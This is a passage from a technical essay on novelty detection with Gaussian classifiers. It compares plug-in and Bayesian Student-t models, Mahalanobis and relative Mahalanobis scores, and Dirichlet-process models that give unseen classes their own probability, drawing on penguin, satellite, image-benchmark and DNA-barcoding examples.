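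The correction is also large. A chi-squared calculation that treated the estimates as exact would give the skull a typicality of about 0.002% for the San men, some 600 times too low. Ambergen instead handles the uncertainty by putting an interval around the typicality itself. After a correction for bias, the skull's squared distances to the San and Zulu men are almost equal, at 28.6, and the best estimate of the typicality is 0.26% for both. The approximate 95% interval is 0 to 32% for the San men and 0 to 15% for the Zulu men. Ambergen still concluded that the skull was not typical of any of the groups, even though the class probability for the Zulu men was 94%. When Ambergen pooled the covariances, the San men had the highest class probability instead, at 75%.

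When classes have separate covariances, switching from the plug-in density to the Student-t density can change which of two inputs looks more unusual, even if all classes have the same number of examples. A Gaussian density contains the factor |S|^(−1/2), which gives compact classes a higher peak. Suppose two classes have five examples each and two measurements, and the determinant of one class's covariance matrix is a hundredth of the other's. One input lies 2 units from the wide class, another lies 3.5 units from the compact class, and each is very far from the other class. The plug-in density is lower for the second input, but the Student-t density is lower for the first. This is because the Student-t has heavier tails, so the second input's extra distance lowers its density by less than the compact class's higher peak raises it. A detector that compared only the distances would rank the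 two inputs the same way under both models.

Scoring inputs by the summed density of all the classes, instead of the density of the nearest class, can also change how they rank, even with a pooled covariance and equal class sizes. An input moderately far from two classes may then look more or less unusual than one slightly closer to a single class, depending on how fast the densities' tails fall.

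Informative priors change the order for a different reason: they alter the covariance matrix. Suppose two measurements each have a true variance of 1, but their variances in a small sample are 1 and, by chance, 0.1. An input 3 units from the mean in the first measurement has a D² of 9. An input 1 unit from the mean in the second has a D² of 10, so it looks more unusual. A prior centred on a variance of 1 for both measurements, with the same weight as the data, raises the second variance to 0.55. The second input's D² falls to 1.8, which reverses the order and, in this case, matches the order given by the true variances.

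This could improve detection, but the improvement doesn't come from the heavy tails. For a single class, a plug-in Gaussian with the same adjusted mean and covariance would rank inputs exactly as the Student-t distribution does. Statisticians often adjust covariance matrices this way without any Bayesian argument. The Bayesian version does offer a principled way to decide how much to adjust, and Linderman and colleagues' ImageNet results show that this choice can change AUROC by several points.

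### The same score inside neural networks

The best-known use of the Mahalanobis distance in novelty detection today is a plug-in method. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to a neural network already trained as a classifier. They run the training images through the network and record its features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. They then calculate the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes. A new image's score is minus its squared distance to the nearest class mean, so familiar images score higher. Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, call the approach widely adopted. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the image's distance to the training data as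 a whole from its distance to the nearest class mean.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of the same form as a network's final layer. This makes it plausible that a network's features are Gaussian but doesn't prove it.

In one test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and gave it photographs of house numbers as novel inputs. The AUROC was 89.9% with the highest class probability as the score and 93.9% with the Mahalanobis score. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the share of house numbers detected rose from 32% to 55%. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each class, so the equal-ranking proof applies, and a version that integrated out the means and the covariance would have produced exactly the same 93.9% and 55%.

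Lee and colleagues then added two refinements, which together raised the AUROC to 99.1% and the share caught to 96%. One slightly alters each image before scoring it, to bring it closer to the nearest class. The method uses only the sign of the change for each pixel, and the Student-t density would give the same signs, so this step wouldn't distinguish the two models either. The other adds up weighted distances from several layers of the network. Here the Student-t density could in principle rank the images differently, because it transforms each layer's contribution nonlinearly before the sum. With thousands of training images per class, though, the transformation would be very nearly linear.

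The threshold wouldn't move much either. If the features were Gaussian, a chi-squared cut-off meant to flag 5% of familiar images would flag about 7% for a network with 512 features and ten classes of 5,000 training images each. Departures from a Gaussian shape may well matter more than this difference. The network also learned its features from the same training images, which can make the classes look tighter than they are for new images, and the F formula doesn't correct for this. Lee and colleagues avoid both problems by reporting detection at a threshold that passes 95% of familiar test images.

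Separate covariances, which can change the order, didn't help when Dua and colleagues compared scores using hand X-rays with altered brightness as novel inputs. The score with one shared covariance had an average AUROC of 82.1%, and a version with a separate covariance for each of eight clusters had 81.7%. The second version also grouped the images without using their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the covariances. Both did much better than the highest class probability, which had 67.8%.

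## Does the wider distribution make the classifier less sure of its label far from the data?

In the simplest case, the wider distribution does make the classifier less sure, but often only at distances where the input's density is already low enough to identify it as unfamiliar. When the classes have different spreads or different numbers of training examples, averaging over the parameters can leave the classifier nearly certain of one label for every distant input.

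### Along the line between two classes

Take one measurement and two classes, with estimated means of −1 and +1, a pooled standard deviation of 1, ten training examples in each class and equal class shares. It is easiest to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of one class probability divided by the other. Let D₁ be the distance to the upper mean, +1, and D₂ the distance to the lower one. In the plug-in model, the log-odds in favour of the upper class are

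(D₂² − D₁²) / 2 = ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / 2 = 2x

The log-odds are linear in x, so they grow without limit. At x = 10, nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, they reach 20, so the probability of the class with the lower mean is about 2 in a billion.

In the Student-t model, with the same uninformative prior as before, the log-odds are

((N − K + 1)/2) · ln[(c + D₂²) / (c + D₁²)], where c = (1 + 1/n)(N − K)

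With ten examples per class, the multiplier is 9.5 and c is 19.8. The formula now contains a ratio of squared distances instead of a difference. Very far from the data, this ratio approaches one, so the log-odds return to zero. The table gives the probability of the upper class.

| x | Plug-in | Student-t, 10 per class | Student-t, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 85% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 98.5% | 99.94% |
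| 10 | 99.9999998% | 96% | 99.9998% |
| 100 | ≈ 100% | 59% | 98% |
| 1,000 | ≈ 100% | 51% | 60% |

The model's confidence in its label starts to fall only beyond x = 4.6. It is 85% at the class mean and doesn't drop back to that level until x = 20.8. At x = 4, a density test based on the same Student-t distribution gives the input a typicality of about 1%, yet the model's confidence is 98.5%. A classifier that abstained below 90% confidence would label every input between x = 1.3 and x = 16.1.

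The peak moves outwards with more training data. With 100 examples per class, it lies at x = 14.2, where the model gives the lower class a probability of less than one in a million. In this example, the model's highest log-odds are close to the square root of N, the total number of training examples.

The Bayesian classifier's confidence falls far from the means because the largest plausible standard deviations dominate its average there. If both classes were that wide, means only 2 units apart would hardly distinguish them. To give the same confidence, a plug-in model would need a standard deviation of 1.4 at x = 4, 2.5 at x = 10 and 23 at x = 100.

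So the model treats a distant input as evidence that both classes may be wide. It can't represent the possibility that the input belongs to neither, because the calculation assumes that every input comes from one of the two classes. If that assumption held and the estimates were exactly right, the plug-in classifier's log-odds of 20 at x = 10 would be correct.

Suppose a detector treated low confidence in the label as a sign of novelty, and familiar inputs followed the fitted classes. In the Student-t model with ten examples per class, only 14% of familiar inputs would get a more confident label than an input at x = 10, which is much worse than guessing. At x = 100, the figure would be 90%. In the plug-in model, it would be practically zero for both inputs. Distance to the nearest mean would separate either input from practically all familiar ones.

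### Sideways

The averaged model does better when an input is unusual in a way that doesn't help distinguish the classes. For example, with a second measurement and class means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), moving an input from (1, 0) to (1, 10) adds 100 to its squared distance from each mean. The difference between the squared distances stays at 4, so the plug-in model's confidence stays at 88%. In the averaged (Student-t) model, the ratio inside the logarithm shrinks from 23.8/19.8 to 123.8/119.8, and confidence falls from 85% to 58%.

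Label uncertainty is a better sign of novelty in the Student-t model than in the plug-in model. The label for the input at (1, 10) is less certain than the labels for 91% of familiar inputs in the Student-t model, compared with 52% in the plug-in model. With two classes and a pooled covariance, only one direction affects the plug-in log-odds, however many measurements there are. A new class that differs arbitrarily from the old ones will probably differ mostly in the other directions.

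The gentoo is nearly such a case, because its bill is unusual mainly in depth, where chinstraps and Adélies hardly differ. With the real numbers of birds, 68 chinstraps and 152 Adélies, averaging lowers the probability of "chinstrap" only from 96% to 95%. If the same estimates had come from five birds of each species, with equal class shares and a separate covariance for each species, the plug-in model would give "chinstrap" 98% and the Student-t model 76%.

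That would make a classifier with a 90% threshold abstain, but it would also make the classifier abstain more often on ordinary birds. If the estimates were exactly right, the share of chinstraps whose label had a probability below 90% would rise from 16% to 35%.

Ranking birds by how certain the model is of their labels avoids the need for a threshold. The plug-in model is less certain about the average gentoo than about 70% of familiar birds, and the Student-t model is less certain about it than about 86%, so the improvement is more than a general loss of confidence. But distance to the nearest class mean, which needs no Bayesian averaging, separates them better: the average gentoo is farther away than almost 99% of familiar birds.

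### Where the probabilities settle

With a pooled covariance and the same number of examples in each class, the ratio of the two class densities approaches 1 as the input moves away from the training examples, so the class probabilities approach each class's share of expected inputs. The classifier can therefore still be confident far from the data. If one class makes up 95% of expected inputs, the classifier ends up about 95% sure of that class for any sufficiently strange input, and a rule that rejects inputs below 90% confidence would not reject it.

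Hjort notes that in this balanced case the plug-in and averaged rules always choose the same label, and can differ only in when they choose "doubt". With unequal numbers, the labels themselves can differ. The mean of the smaller class is less certain, so its predictive density is slightly wider, and far enough out the wider density is always the higher one. The odds for class 1 over class 2 tend to

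(π₁/π₂) · [(1 + 1/n₁) / (1 + 1/n₂)]^(ν/2)

where ν = N − K − d + 1 is the number of degrees of freedom. With 10 and 90 examples, one measurement and equal class shares, the odds are 62 to 1, so every extremely distant input gets the smaller class with a probability of about 98%. Taking the shares from the training data, 10% and 90%, only lowers this to 87%. Brümmer, who derives the pooled formula for unequal classes without testing it on data, has slightly more degrees of freedom, and his version tends to 98.5%.

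In one dimension, this limit appears only far from the data. If the smaller class is centred on −1 and the larger one on +1, with a standard deviation of 1 and equal class shares, the classifier picks the larger class from roughly x = 0 to x = 48 and the smaller class everywhere else. With a second measurement, the effect appears much closer to the data in the direction perpendicular to the line between the means. At the point (0, 10), which is equally far from both means, the plug-in model gives each class 50%, whereas the Student-t model gives the smaller class 88%.

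The penguin data are milder. With the pooled model, a bird infinitely unlike either species would get "chinstrap" with a probability of 52%.

In these examples the region for the larger class is closed. It is an interval with one measurement and an ellipse with two. Enis and Geisser had pointed out the general fact behind this. When two Gaussian classes share a covariance and all the parameters are known, the best boundary is a straight line or flat surface. But if the parameters are estimated, plugging in the estimates needn't give the lowest error rate, and the rule that does is usually not linear. They also derived the linear rule with the lowest predictive probability of error. A linear boundary can't close around a class, so this rule avoids that failure, but it also can't abstain far from the data.

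### The class with the fewest examples

Giving each class its own covariance makes the problem much worse. The Student-t density of a class with n examples eventually falls as D^(−n) with distance D, so the density of the class with the fewest examples falls most slowly. Far enough away in any direction, that class has the highest density, and its probability tends to 100%.

This can happen close to the data. Suppose that a class centred on −1 has five examples, a class centred on +1 has twenty, both have a sample standard deviation of 1, and the class shares are equal. An input at x = 5 is four standard deviations from the centre of the larger class and six from the centre of the smaller one, yet the Student-t model already gives the smaller class a probability of 60%. At x = 10, that probability is 99.96%.

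A small bird with a bill 10 mm long and 8 mm deep is 12.9 units from the mean for Adélie penguins and 15.6 from the mean for chinstraps. The plug-in model gives odds of about 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of Adélie. With separate covariances, the Student-t model assigns 97% probability to chinstrap, the more distant species, only because the data include fewer chinstraps. Both answers are wrong, and both would pass a 90% confidence threshold.

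Equal numbers of examples don't solve this. With one measurement, n examples in each class and sample standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the odds tend to

(s₁/s₂)^(n − 1)

times the ratio of the class shares. If one standard deviation is twice the other and n is 10, the odds are 512 to 1 for the wider class. A plug-in model goes to the wider class too, with odds that grow without limit, so here averaging replaces certainty with near-certainty.

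The two sample standard deviations will also differ by chance, even if the classes have the same spread. If they do and each class has ten examples, the larger sample variance will be at least 1.59 times the smaller half the time. This gives distant inputs odds of at least 8 to 1, or a probability of at least about 89%. With 100 examples per class, the sample variances are closer, but the exponent is larger, and the median odds exceed 800 to 1. More data therefore makes this classifier more certain about distant inputs, even though the difference in sample variance is due to chance.

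### The dispute of the 1970s

Statisticians argued about the two approaches in the 1970s, mostly over how much to trust the size of a class probability. Aitchison, Habbema and Kay (1977) wrote about medical diagnosis in *A Critical Comparison of Two Methods of Statistical Discrimination*, where the choice of method could make a clinically important difference. They argued from then recent density estimation theory that some methods should give more realistic assessments, and a simulation strongly supported this.

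In *A Closer Look at Two Alternative Methods of Statistical Discrimination*, Moran and Murphy (1979) replied that the comparison had been somewhat misleading and unfair to the plug-in method. They found that the results were more comparable after standard adjustments for bias. They also showed that the averaged method has a non-Bayesian interpretation.

The bias comes from inverting an estimated covariance matrix. With a pooled covariance and equal class sizes, plug-in log-odds are too large on average by a factor of

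(N − K) / (N − K − d − 1)

For two classes of ten examples each, the factor is 1.125 with one measurement and 2.6 with ten measurements. Dividing the log-odds by this factor removes the bias. In the example with means at −1 and +1, the corrected log-odds are 1.78x, which is close to the Student-t model's value of about 1.83x near the classes. At x = 1, both give the upper class a probability of about 85%.

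But the corrected log-odds are still linear in x. At x = 10 they give the lower class a probability of about 2 in 100 million, while the Student-t model gives it 4%. Correcting by a constant factor can be enough for ordinary inputs and still barely reduce the classifier's confidence on distant ones.

Brendan Murphy, who co-wrote the reply, examined the comparison in much more detail in his doctoral thesis, *On classical and other methods of discriminant analysis and estimation of log-odds* (Murphy, 1981). He is not the Murphy whose derivation of the Student-t distribution appears above. He traces the comparison back to Mosteller and Wallace's study of who wrote the Federalist papers, published in 1963 and 1964. They calculated log-odds both ways, and averaging gave the smaller values.

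Murphy compared the methods by the bias and mean squared error of their log-odds. Error rates would not have distinguished them in the balanced case with a pooled covariance, because the methods assign the same labels. He found that most of the plug-in method's exaggeration of the log-odds was bias, and that correcting it clearly improved the estimates. Bayesian averaging still had a smaller mean squared error, and its remaining bias was towards caution. Its advantage was very large when the true log-odds were large, but modest when they were small.

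That result is more favourable to averaging than the 1979 abstract suggests, with two exceptions. The averaged log-odds were sensitive to unequal class sizes, which fits the pull towards the smaller class described above, and Murphy proposed an adjustment for this. The bias-corrected plug-in estimates also seemed preferable when the classes had different but proportional covariance matrices.

Murphy also considered a third estimate of a class density, which is unbiased at every point. It is exactly zero wherever D² exceeds (n − 1)²/n, or beyond about 2.8 standard deviations with ten examples. An input can therefore have zero density under both classes, which leaves the class probability undefined, and Murphy thought the approach unproductive for that reason. Hjort saw a possible use for the estimate in treating inputs in the zero region as outliers. But the cut-off is poor because it doesn't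 depend on the number of measurements. With ten examples, about 2% of new members of a class would fall in its zero region if there were one measurement, and more than half would if there were five.

None of this work was about novel inputs. Murphy defines discriminant analysis as allocating an observation already known to come from one of the listed populations. In his comparison, inputs with large log-odds really are far on one side of the boundary, so the classifier should be highly confident about them.

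### Minka's simulation

Minka looked at error rates instead. He simulated two equally common Gaussian classes, one with a true mean of 0 in every measurement and the other with a true mean of 1. He drew their covariance matrices independently at random, so the classes usually had quite different shapes. He also varied the number of measurements and the number of training examples. After fitting each classifier, he estimated its error rate on 50,000 test points drawn from the two classes.

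He compared four methods, all with separate covariances:

- The maximum-likelihood plug-in model divides the sums of squares by n.
- The unbiased plug-in model divides them by n − 1.
- The approximate Bayesian model is a Gaussian with the same covariance as the Student-t distribution.
- The exact Bayesian model is the Student-t distribution itself.

Minka measured how far each of the other methods closed the gap in errors between the maximum-likelihood method and the best possible classifier. A value of 0.5 means that a method removed half of the avoidable errors. He averaged the values over 20 random pairs of classes.

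When both classes had the same number of training examples, the exact Bayesian method performed best, followed by the approximate one and then the unbiased plug-in. The differences were larger when one class had twice as many examples as the other. Minka concluded that averaging is preferable even with an uninformative prior, especially with many measurements and small, uneven training sets, but that the difference is negligible with large training sets. Because the approximate method also outperformed the plug-in, part of the gain seems to come from the wider covariance and not to need the heavy tails.

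Uneven training sets are also where the Student-t model fails far from the data. The extra width it gives a class with few examples causes both results. Such a class probably extends farther than its sample suggests, so widening it recovers members that a plug-in model would assign to the other class. Minka's test points all came from the two trained classes, and most lay where the extra width helps. An input from neither class may lie so far out that the extra width decides its label.

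### Learning from one or five examples

Very small training sets are still common in few-shot recognition, where a classifier learns new classes from a handful of labelled images. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) introduces MetaQDA, which fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class, using the features of an already trained network. Since one image is not enough to estimate a covariance, MetaQDA learns a normal-inverse-Wishart prior from many practice tasks on other classes.

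Zhang and colleagues tested two versions, one that plugs in the most probable mean and covariance given the prior and the examples, and one that integrates both out and uses the Student-t distribution. They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into 20 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The table shows their results for miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with a small network (Conv-4) and a much larger one (WRN). The last two columns show results after temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's log-probabilities by one constant chosen on separate data.

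| Network and examples per class | Plug-in | Student-t | Plug-in, rescaled | Student-t, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4, one | 8.0% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Conv-4, five | 5.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| WRN, one | 31.2% | 30.7% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| WRN, five | 17.4% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The Student-t version was better calibrated every time. But rescaling by a constant helped the plug-in version more than averaging did, and in three of the four rows it made the two versions almost equally well calibrated. Moran and Murphy had found much the same about bias correction. In the fourth row, the large network with one example per class, rescaling widened the gap from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

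The prior mattered more than averaging over the parameters. With Conv-4 and five examples, a plain Gaussian classifier with no prior had a calibration error of 26.8%. Adding the learned prior reduced it to 5.3%, and averaging over the parameters reduced it by another 2.4 points. The effect of the prior is even clearer in accuracy, which was 34% without a prior, 71% with a simple hand-made one and 73% with the learned one. The 2.4-point difference may not be due to averaging alone, since the versions with and without it each learned their own prior.

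Zhang and colleagues also report "cross-domain" and "out-of-domain" tests, which measure how well the prior transfers to new kinds of images. In one of them, they learned the prior from miniImageNet and then classified photographs of bird species. With the large network and one example per class, accuracy was 53.8%, against 49.7% for a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. The classifier had a labelled photograph of every species in the test, so a correct label was always available. None of the tests includes an image for which every label is wrong.

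### Another year's satellite images

Bilson and Pustogvar tested Gaussian classifiers in conditions closer to those of deployment. They trained the classifiers on ten measurements per pixel from satellite images of part of Scotland, taken on 1 June 2020 and 1 June 2021, and tested each one on both the year it was trained on and the other year. They compared the Student-t model with two plug-in Gaussian classifiers, one with separate covariances and one with a pooled covariance, and with a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

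The plug-in classifier with separate covariances performed the same as the Student-t model with large training sets, but worse with small ones. At the smallest size, about 190 pixels, it couldn't be fitted because there were too few settlement pixels to give an invertible covariance matrix. When the test year differed from the training year, the Student-t model had the lowest Brier score (the average squared error of the class probabilities), and its score changed least with the size of the training set. Part of this advantage again comes from the prior, which keeps the covariance matrix invertible.

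A change of year alters the familiar classes but adds no new one. Bilson and Pustogvar used four of the six official land types: forest, cropland, grassland and settlements. The area had no wetlands, and they excluded the catch-all class for other land because none of its pixels passed their checks. To pass, a pixel needed a stable label over three years and high confidence from an earlier classifier. Only 4.7% of the area's pixels passed, and the test pixels were drawn from these too. Anyone mapping the whole area would also have to label the other 95%, including any pixels in the catch-all class.

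The far-field formula gives some idea of how the classifier might label the strangest of those pixels. In Bilson and Pustogvar's model, the density of a class with n training pixels eventually falls as D^(−(n + 13)), so the class with the fewest training pixels gets nearly all the probability far from the data. In their smallest training set that class is settlements, so the model would map a sufficiently odd patch of bare rock or water as a built-up area, with a probability close to 100%.

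## Can a Bayesian classifier give an unseen class its own probability?

A classifier with no class for bare rock can map it as a built-up area with near certainty, because Bayes' rule divides by a sum over the listed classes only. One remedy is to add a class to the sum for anything new. That class needs a density, but a plug-in model has no examples from which to estimate one. A Bayesian model can use the prior predictive density, which averages the class density over the prior instead of the posterior. This density describes where members of a class would fall if we knew only what we assume about classes in general.

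### A class with no examples

Brümmer calls his classifier "openset" because it can include a class with no training examples. He gives the mean of every class a Gaussian prior centred on the origin, with covariance Σ/r, where Σ is the covariance that all the classes share. The prior carries the same weight as r observations. The scale of a class's Student-t density is then proportional to 1 + 1/(r + n), where n is the number of training examples in the class. For an unseen class n is zero, so the scale is proportional to 1 + 1/r, and the density is centred on the origin. The degrees of freedom are the same for seen and unseen classes.

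We saw that in a pooled model, the class with the fewest examples becomes the most probable far from the data. With an empty class in the model, that class is the empty one, which is what we want for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are two known classes with ten examples each, one measurement, r = 0.1 and equal weights for all three classes. As the input moves farther from the data, the odds of the empty class against either known class approach about 10 billion to 1.

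This only works if r is greater than zero. As r shrinks, the empty class spreads over a larger region, and its density at any given point falls towards zero. The uninformative priors behind most of the earlier formulas therefore can't describe a new class. The prior has to specify how far apart classes tend to be, and Brümmer suggests setting r to the value that makes the training data most probable.

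### How much weight the new class gets

Linderman and colleagues use a Dirichlet process mixture, a standard Bayesian model for data with an unknown number of clusters. It weights each known class by its number of training examples, N_k, and the new class by a constant α:

P(class k | x) ∝ N_k · p(x | data_k)

P(new class | x) ∝ α · p(x)

Here p(x | data_k) is the posterior predictive density of class k, and p(x) is the prior predictive density. Before we observe x, the probability that it belongs to a new class is α/(N + α), where N is the total number of training examples.

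A classifier trained on the earlier 152 Adélies and 68 chinstraps could use only bill depth, which has a standard deviation of 1.2 mm within each species. If average depths vary between species with a standard deviation of 3 mm around 18.3 mm, the prior predictive density is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.2 mm. For a bill 13 mm deep, this density is 0.032 per millimetre, while the density for each known species is about 0.00002 or less. With α = 1, the weights are 0.032 for a new species and 0.004 for the known ones together, so the probability that the bird belongs to a new species is 89%.

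The average gentoo, at 15.0 mm, is a harder case. The table shows how its probability of being new depends on α. It also shows how many Adélies and chinstraps a classifier would wrongly call new if it applied that label to every penguin with more than a 50% probability of being new.

| α | Chance of a new species before measuring | Probability that the average gentoo is new | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
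| 0.18 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 10% | 53% | 0.7% |
| 114 | 34% | 84% | 5% |

So α acts as a threshold. Finding two species among 220 birds is most probable when α is about 0.18, but a classifier using that value would miss nearly every gentoo. The estimate assumes that new species will keep appearing as rarely as they did in the training data, which is a poor assumption if someone deliberately collected only two species. A false-alarm rate of 5% would require α = 114, which is hard to defend as a belief about how often new penguin species appear.

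Linderman and colleagues prove the general version of this, for any Dirichlet process mixture. The log-odds that an input is familiar are

C̃(x) − ln(α/N̄), where C̃(x) = ln Σ_k (N_k/N̄) · p(x | data_k) / p(x)

and N̄ is the average class size. Changing α shifts the log-odds of every input by the same amount, so it can't affect the AUROC. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two densities. That is a real departure from the detectors discussed so far, which look only at how low the density is under the known classes.

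### A plug-in score that does nearly the same

A ratio of this kind was already in use without the Bayesian argument. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, noticed that the Mahalanobis score often fails on near novelty and proposed the relative Mahalanobis score:

C(x) = max_k [D₀²(x) − D_k²(x)]

D_k is the distance to the mean of class k, using the pooled within-class covariance. D₀ is the distance to the mean of all the training data, using their overall covariance. Up to a constant, the difference in brackets is twice the log ratio of the Gaussian density for class k to the density of a single "background" Gaussian for all the training data. A low score means the input looks unusual.

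The subtraction cancels directions in which the classes don't differ. In such a direction, the overall spread equals the spread within classes, so an unusual value adds the same amount to both distances. Networks have many such features. In Linderman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 58.9% on near novelty, and the relative score had 80.2%.

It can also remove the evidence, such as the gentoo's shallow bill, because the two known species hardly differ in bill depth. With both bill measurements and the spreads assumed earlier, the average gentoo has D₀² = 8.92 and a squared distance of 8.22 from the chinstrap mean, which gives it a relative score of 0.71. The average Adélie scores 0.31. The relative score therefore ranks the gentoo as more ordinary than the Adélie, even though the gentoo lies 2.9 units from the nearest class mean.

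Any prior estimated from the known classes carries this risk, because it assumes that new classes will differ from the old ones in the same ways that the old ones differ from each other. The bill-depth example worked because it assumed a spread of 3 mm between species, which nobody would guess from two averages only 0.1 mm apart. A thousand ImageNet classes give a much better idea of what another class might look like than two penguin species do.

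Linderman and colleagues' second proposition connects the relative score to a version of the mixture model with one fixed covariance for all classes and a Gaussian prior on their means. If the classes are tight compared with the overall spread and have many examples, C̃(x) is close to half of C(x) plus a constant, with high probability. The bound on the gap includes ln K, where K is the number of classes, and this term is about 6.9 for a thousand classes. It appears because the mixture sums over the classes while the relative score takes only the best one, and the two differ most when many classes fit about equally well.

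The proposition can't explain the agreement on CIFAR-10, because its tightness condition fails there. Ten class means span at most nine directions in the network's 512-dimensional feature space, and in the remaining directions the classes are as wide as the data as a whole. A simpler explanation is that the new class is the background Gaussian of the relative score. For the CIFAR tests, Linderman and colleagues set the covariance of the prior on the means to the observed covariance of the class means. The prior predictive density adds the within-class covariance, which gives the overall covariance of the data.

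### Four versions on image benchmarks

Linderman and colleagues tested four versions of the mixture model, which integrate out different parameters:

- The tied version integrates out only the class means. It plugs in one covariance matrix for all classes, so its predictive densities are Gaussian.
- The full version integrates out a mean and a complete covariance matrix for each class, which gives multivariate Student-t densities.
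- The diagonal version integrates out a mean and a variance for each feature in each class. It ignores correlations within a class, and its densities are products of one-dimensional Student-t densities.
- The coupled-diagonal version also integrates out one scale factor per class, which raises or lowers the expected variances of all its features together.

None of them is fully Bayesian, because each plugs in prior settings chosen to fit the training data, such as how strongly to pull a class's covariance towards the average.

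The last three versions exist because real classes seem to have different covariances. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes, using 128 combined features, and found that they differed by more than sampling error alone would explain. A class with a larger variance than average in one feature also tended to have larger variances in the others, and the scale factor captures this pattern.

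They used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for novelty detection. The table gives the AUROC in percent for near and far novelty.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.36 | 91.80 | 80.33 | 78.88 | 75.80 | 86.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 85.41 | 90.15 | 58.86 | 69.29 | 78.97 | 92.57 |
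| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.97 | 80.03 | 92.59 |
| Tied | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.98 | 79.28 | 92.70 |
| Full | 90.63 | 93.50 | 79.22 | 81.20 | 70.66 | 86.31 |
| Diagonal | 89.14 | 90.86 | 79.22 | 82.88 | 80.60 | 90.85 |
| Coupled diagonal | 88.30 | 90.70 | 78.05 | 79.29 | 80.98 | 90.72 |

On both CIFAR collections, the tied version matches the plug-in relative score to within 0.01 points. On ImageNet, Linderman and colleagues used a wider prior for the means, which worked better for the tied version. The two scores differ slightly on ImageNet, with each sometimes higher than the other.

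The full-covariance version is the best of the seven on CIFAR-10, by 0.8 points on near novelty and 1.1 on far. Results varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between networks trained from different random starts, so the gain is probably real. On ImageNet, where we saw it overfit, it has to estimate about 295 million distinct covariance entries, compared with 768,000 variances for the diagonal version.

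The coupled-diagonal version has the best result on near novelty for ImageNet, 80.98%, but nearly all of its gain over the relative score comes from one of the two near-novelty collections. On far novelty, it is 1.9 points worse. It also labels familiar images less accurately than the tied version, with 76.5% correct against 80.4%, though a designer could take the labels from another classifier.

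The results also depend on preprocessing. Linderman and colleagues rescaled and rotated the features so that the average covariance within classes became diagonal. Without this step, the coupled-diagonal version's AUROC on near novelty for ImageNet is only 79.5%, below that of the relative score, which rescaling and rotation barely affect. On CIFAR-10, the step lowered the coupled-diagonal version's AUROC from 90.1% to 88.3%. On ImageNet, it also lowered the AUROC of a simple baseline, the highest class probability, from 78.3% to 75.8%, so the table makes that baseline look weaker than it is.

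### Where the gains come from

Averaging over the class means has almost no effect in these tests. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so uncertainty about its mean widens its density by a factor of only 1 + 1/5,000.

The full version's gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes mostly from letting the classes have different covariances, because each class has about ten images per feature, enough to largely determine its own covariance matrix. Linderman and colleagues didn't report a plug-in version with separate covariances on CIFAR-10, so we don't know exactly how much the averaging adds.

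Heavy tails can't explain much of the diagonal versions' gain on ImageNet either. With about 1,300 images per class, integrating out the mean and variance of a single feature raises its density at five standard deviations by about 13%. These versions add a separate variance for each class and feature.

In simulations, Linderman and colleagues drew ten classes of two-dimensional points from their full model and used points from its prior predictive density as the novel inputs. The full model's advantage over the relative score was largest when the covariances differed strongly between classes, and it shrank as they became more alike. They also tried a plug-in relative score with a separate covariance for each class. It did well only when classes had enough examples, and the Bayesian versions clearly beat it when classes were small.

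So with few examples, some part of the Bayesian treatment helps. It could be the averaging or the prior, which pulls each class's covariance towards the average. Testing a plug-in model with the same adjusted covariances would separate the two effects, but the simulations don't include one. MetaQDA's few-shot tests did make a similar comparison, and the prior mattered far more than the averaging. The simulations also favour the full model, because the novel inputs came from exactly the distribution it assumes.

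Linderman and colleagues conclude that their models are most useful when classes have few examples relative to the number of features. The image results fit this conclusion less well. The full version did best on CIFAR-10, which has the most images per feature, and lost on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class for 512 features. When they reduced the number of ImageNet features, the full version's AUROC stopped improving at about 128 features. The diagonal version beat the tied one on near novelty at every feature count, but beat it on far novelty only with fewer features.

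A correction that takes much less computation may achieve some of the same effect. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the uneven performance of Mahalanobis scores to large variations in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved the scores across 44 networks. This changes the features but not the plug-in model.

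### Finding new species by their DNA

Biologists routinely find new species, and a library of known species contains evidence about how often new ones appear. *Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding allowing discovery of new taxa* (Zito, Rigon and Dunson, 2022) introduces BayesANT, a classifier for insects and their relatives. It uses a DNA barcode, a short stretch of a standard gene, to place an animal in the taxonomic tree from class down to species. At every rank, it can assign the animal to a known taxon or a new one.

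BayesANT uses a Pitman–Yor process, which extends the Dirichlet process with a second number, σ. After n sequences from k groups, the chance that the next one belongs to a new group is

(α + σk) / (α + n)

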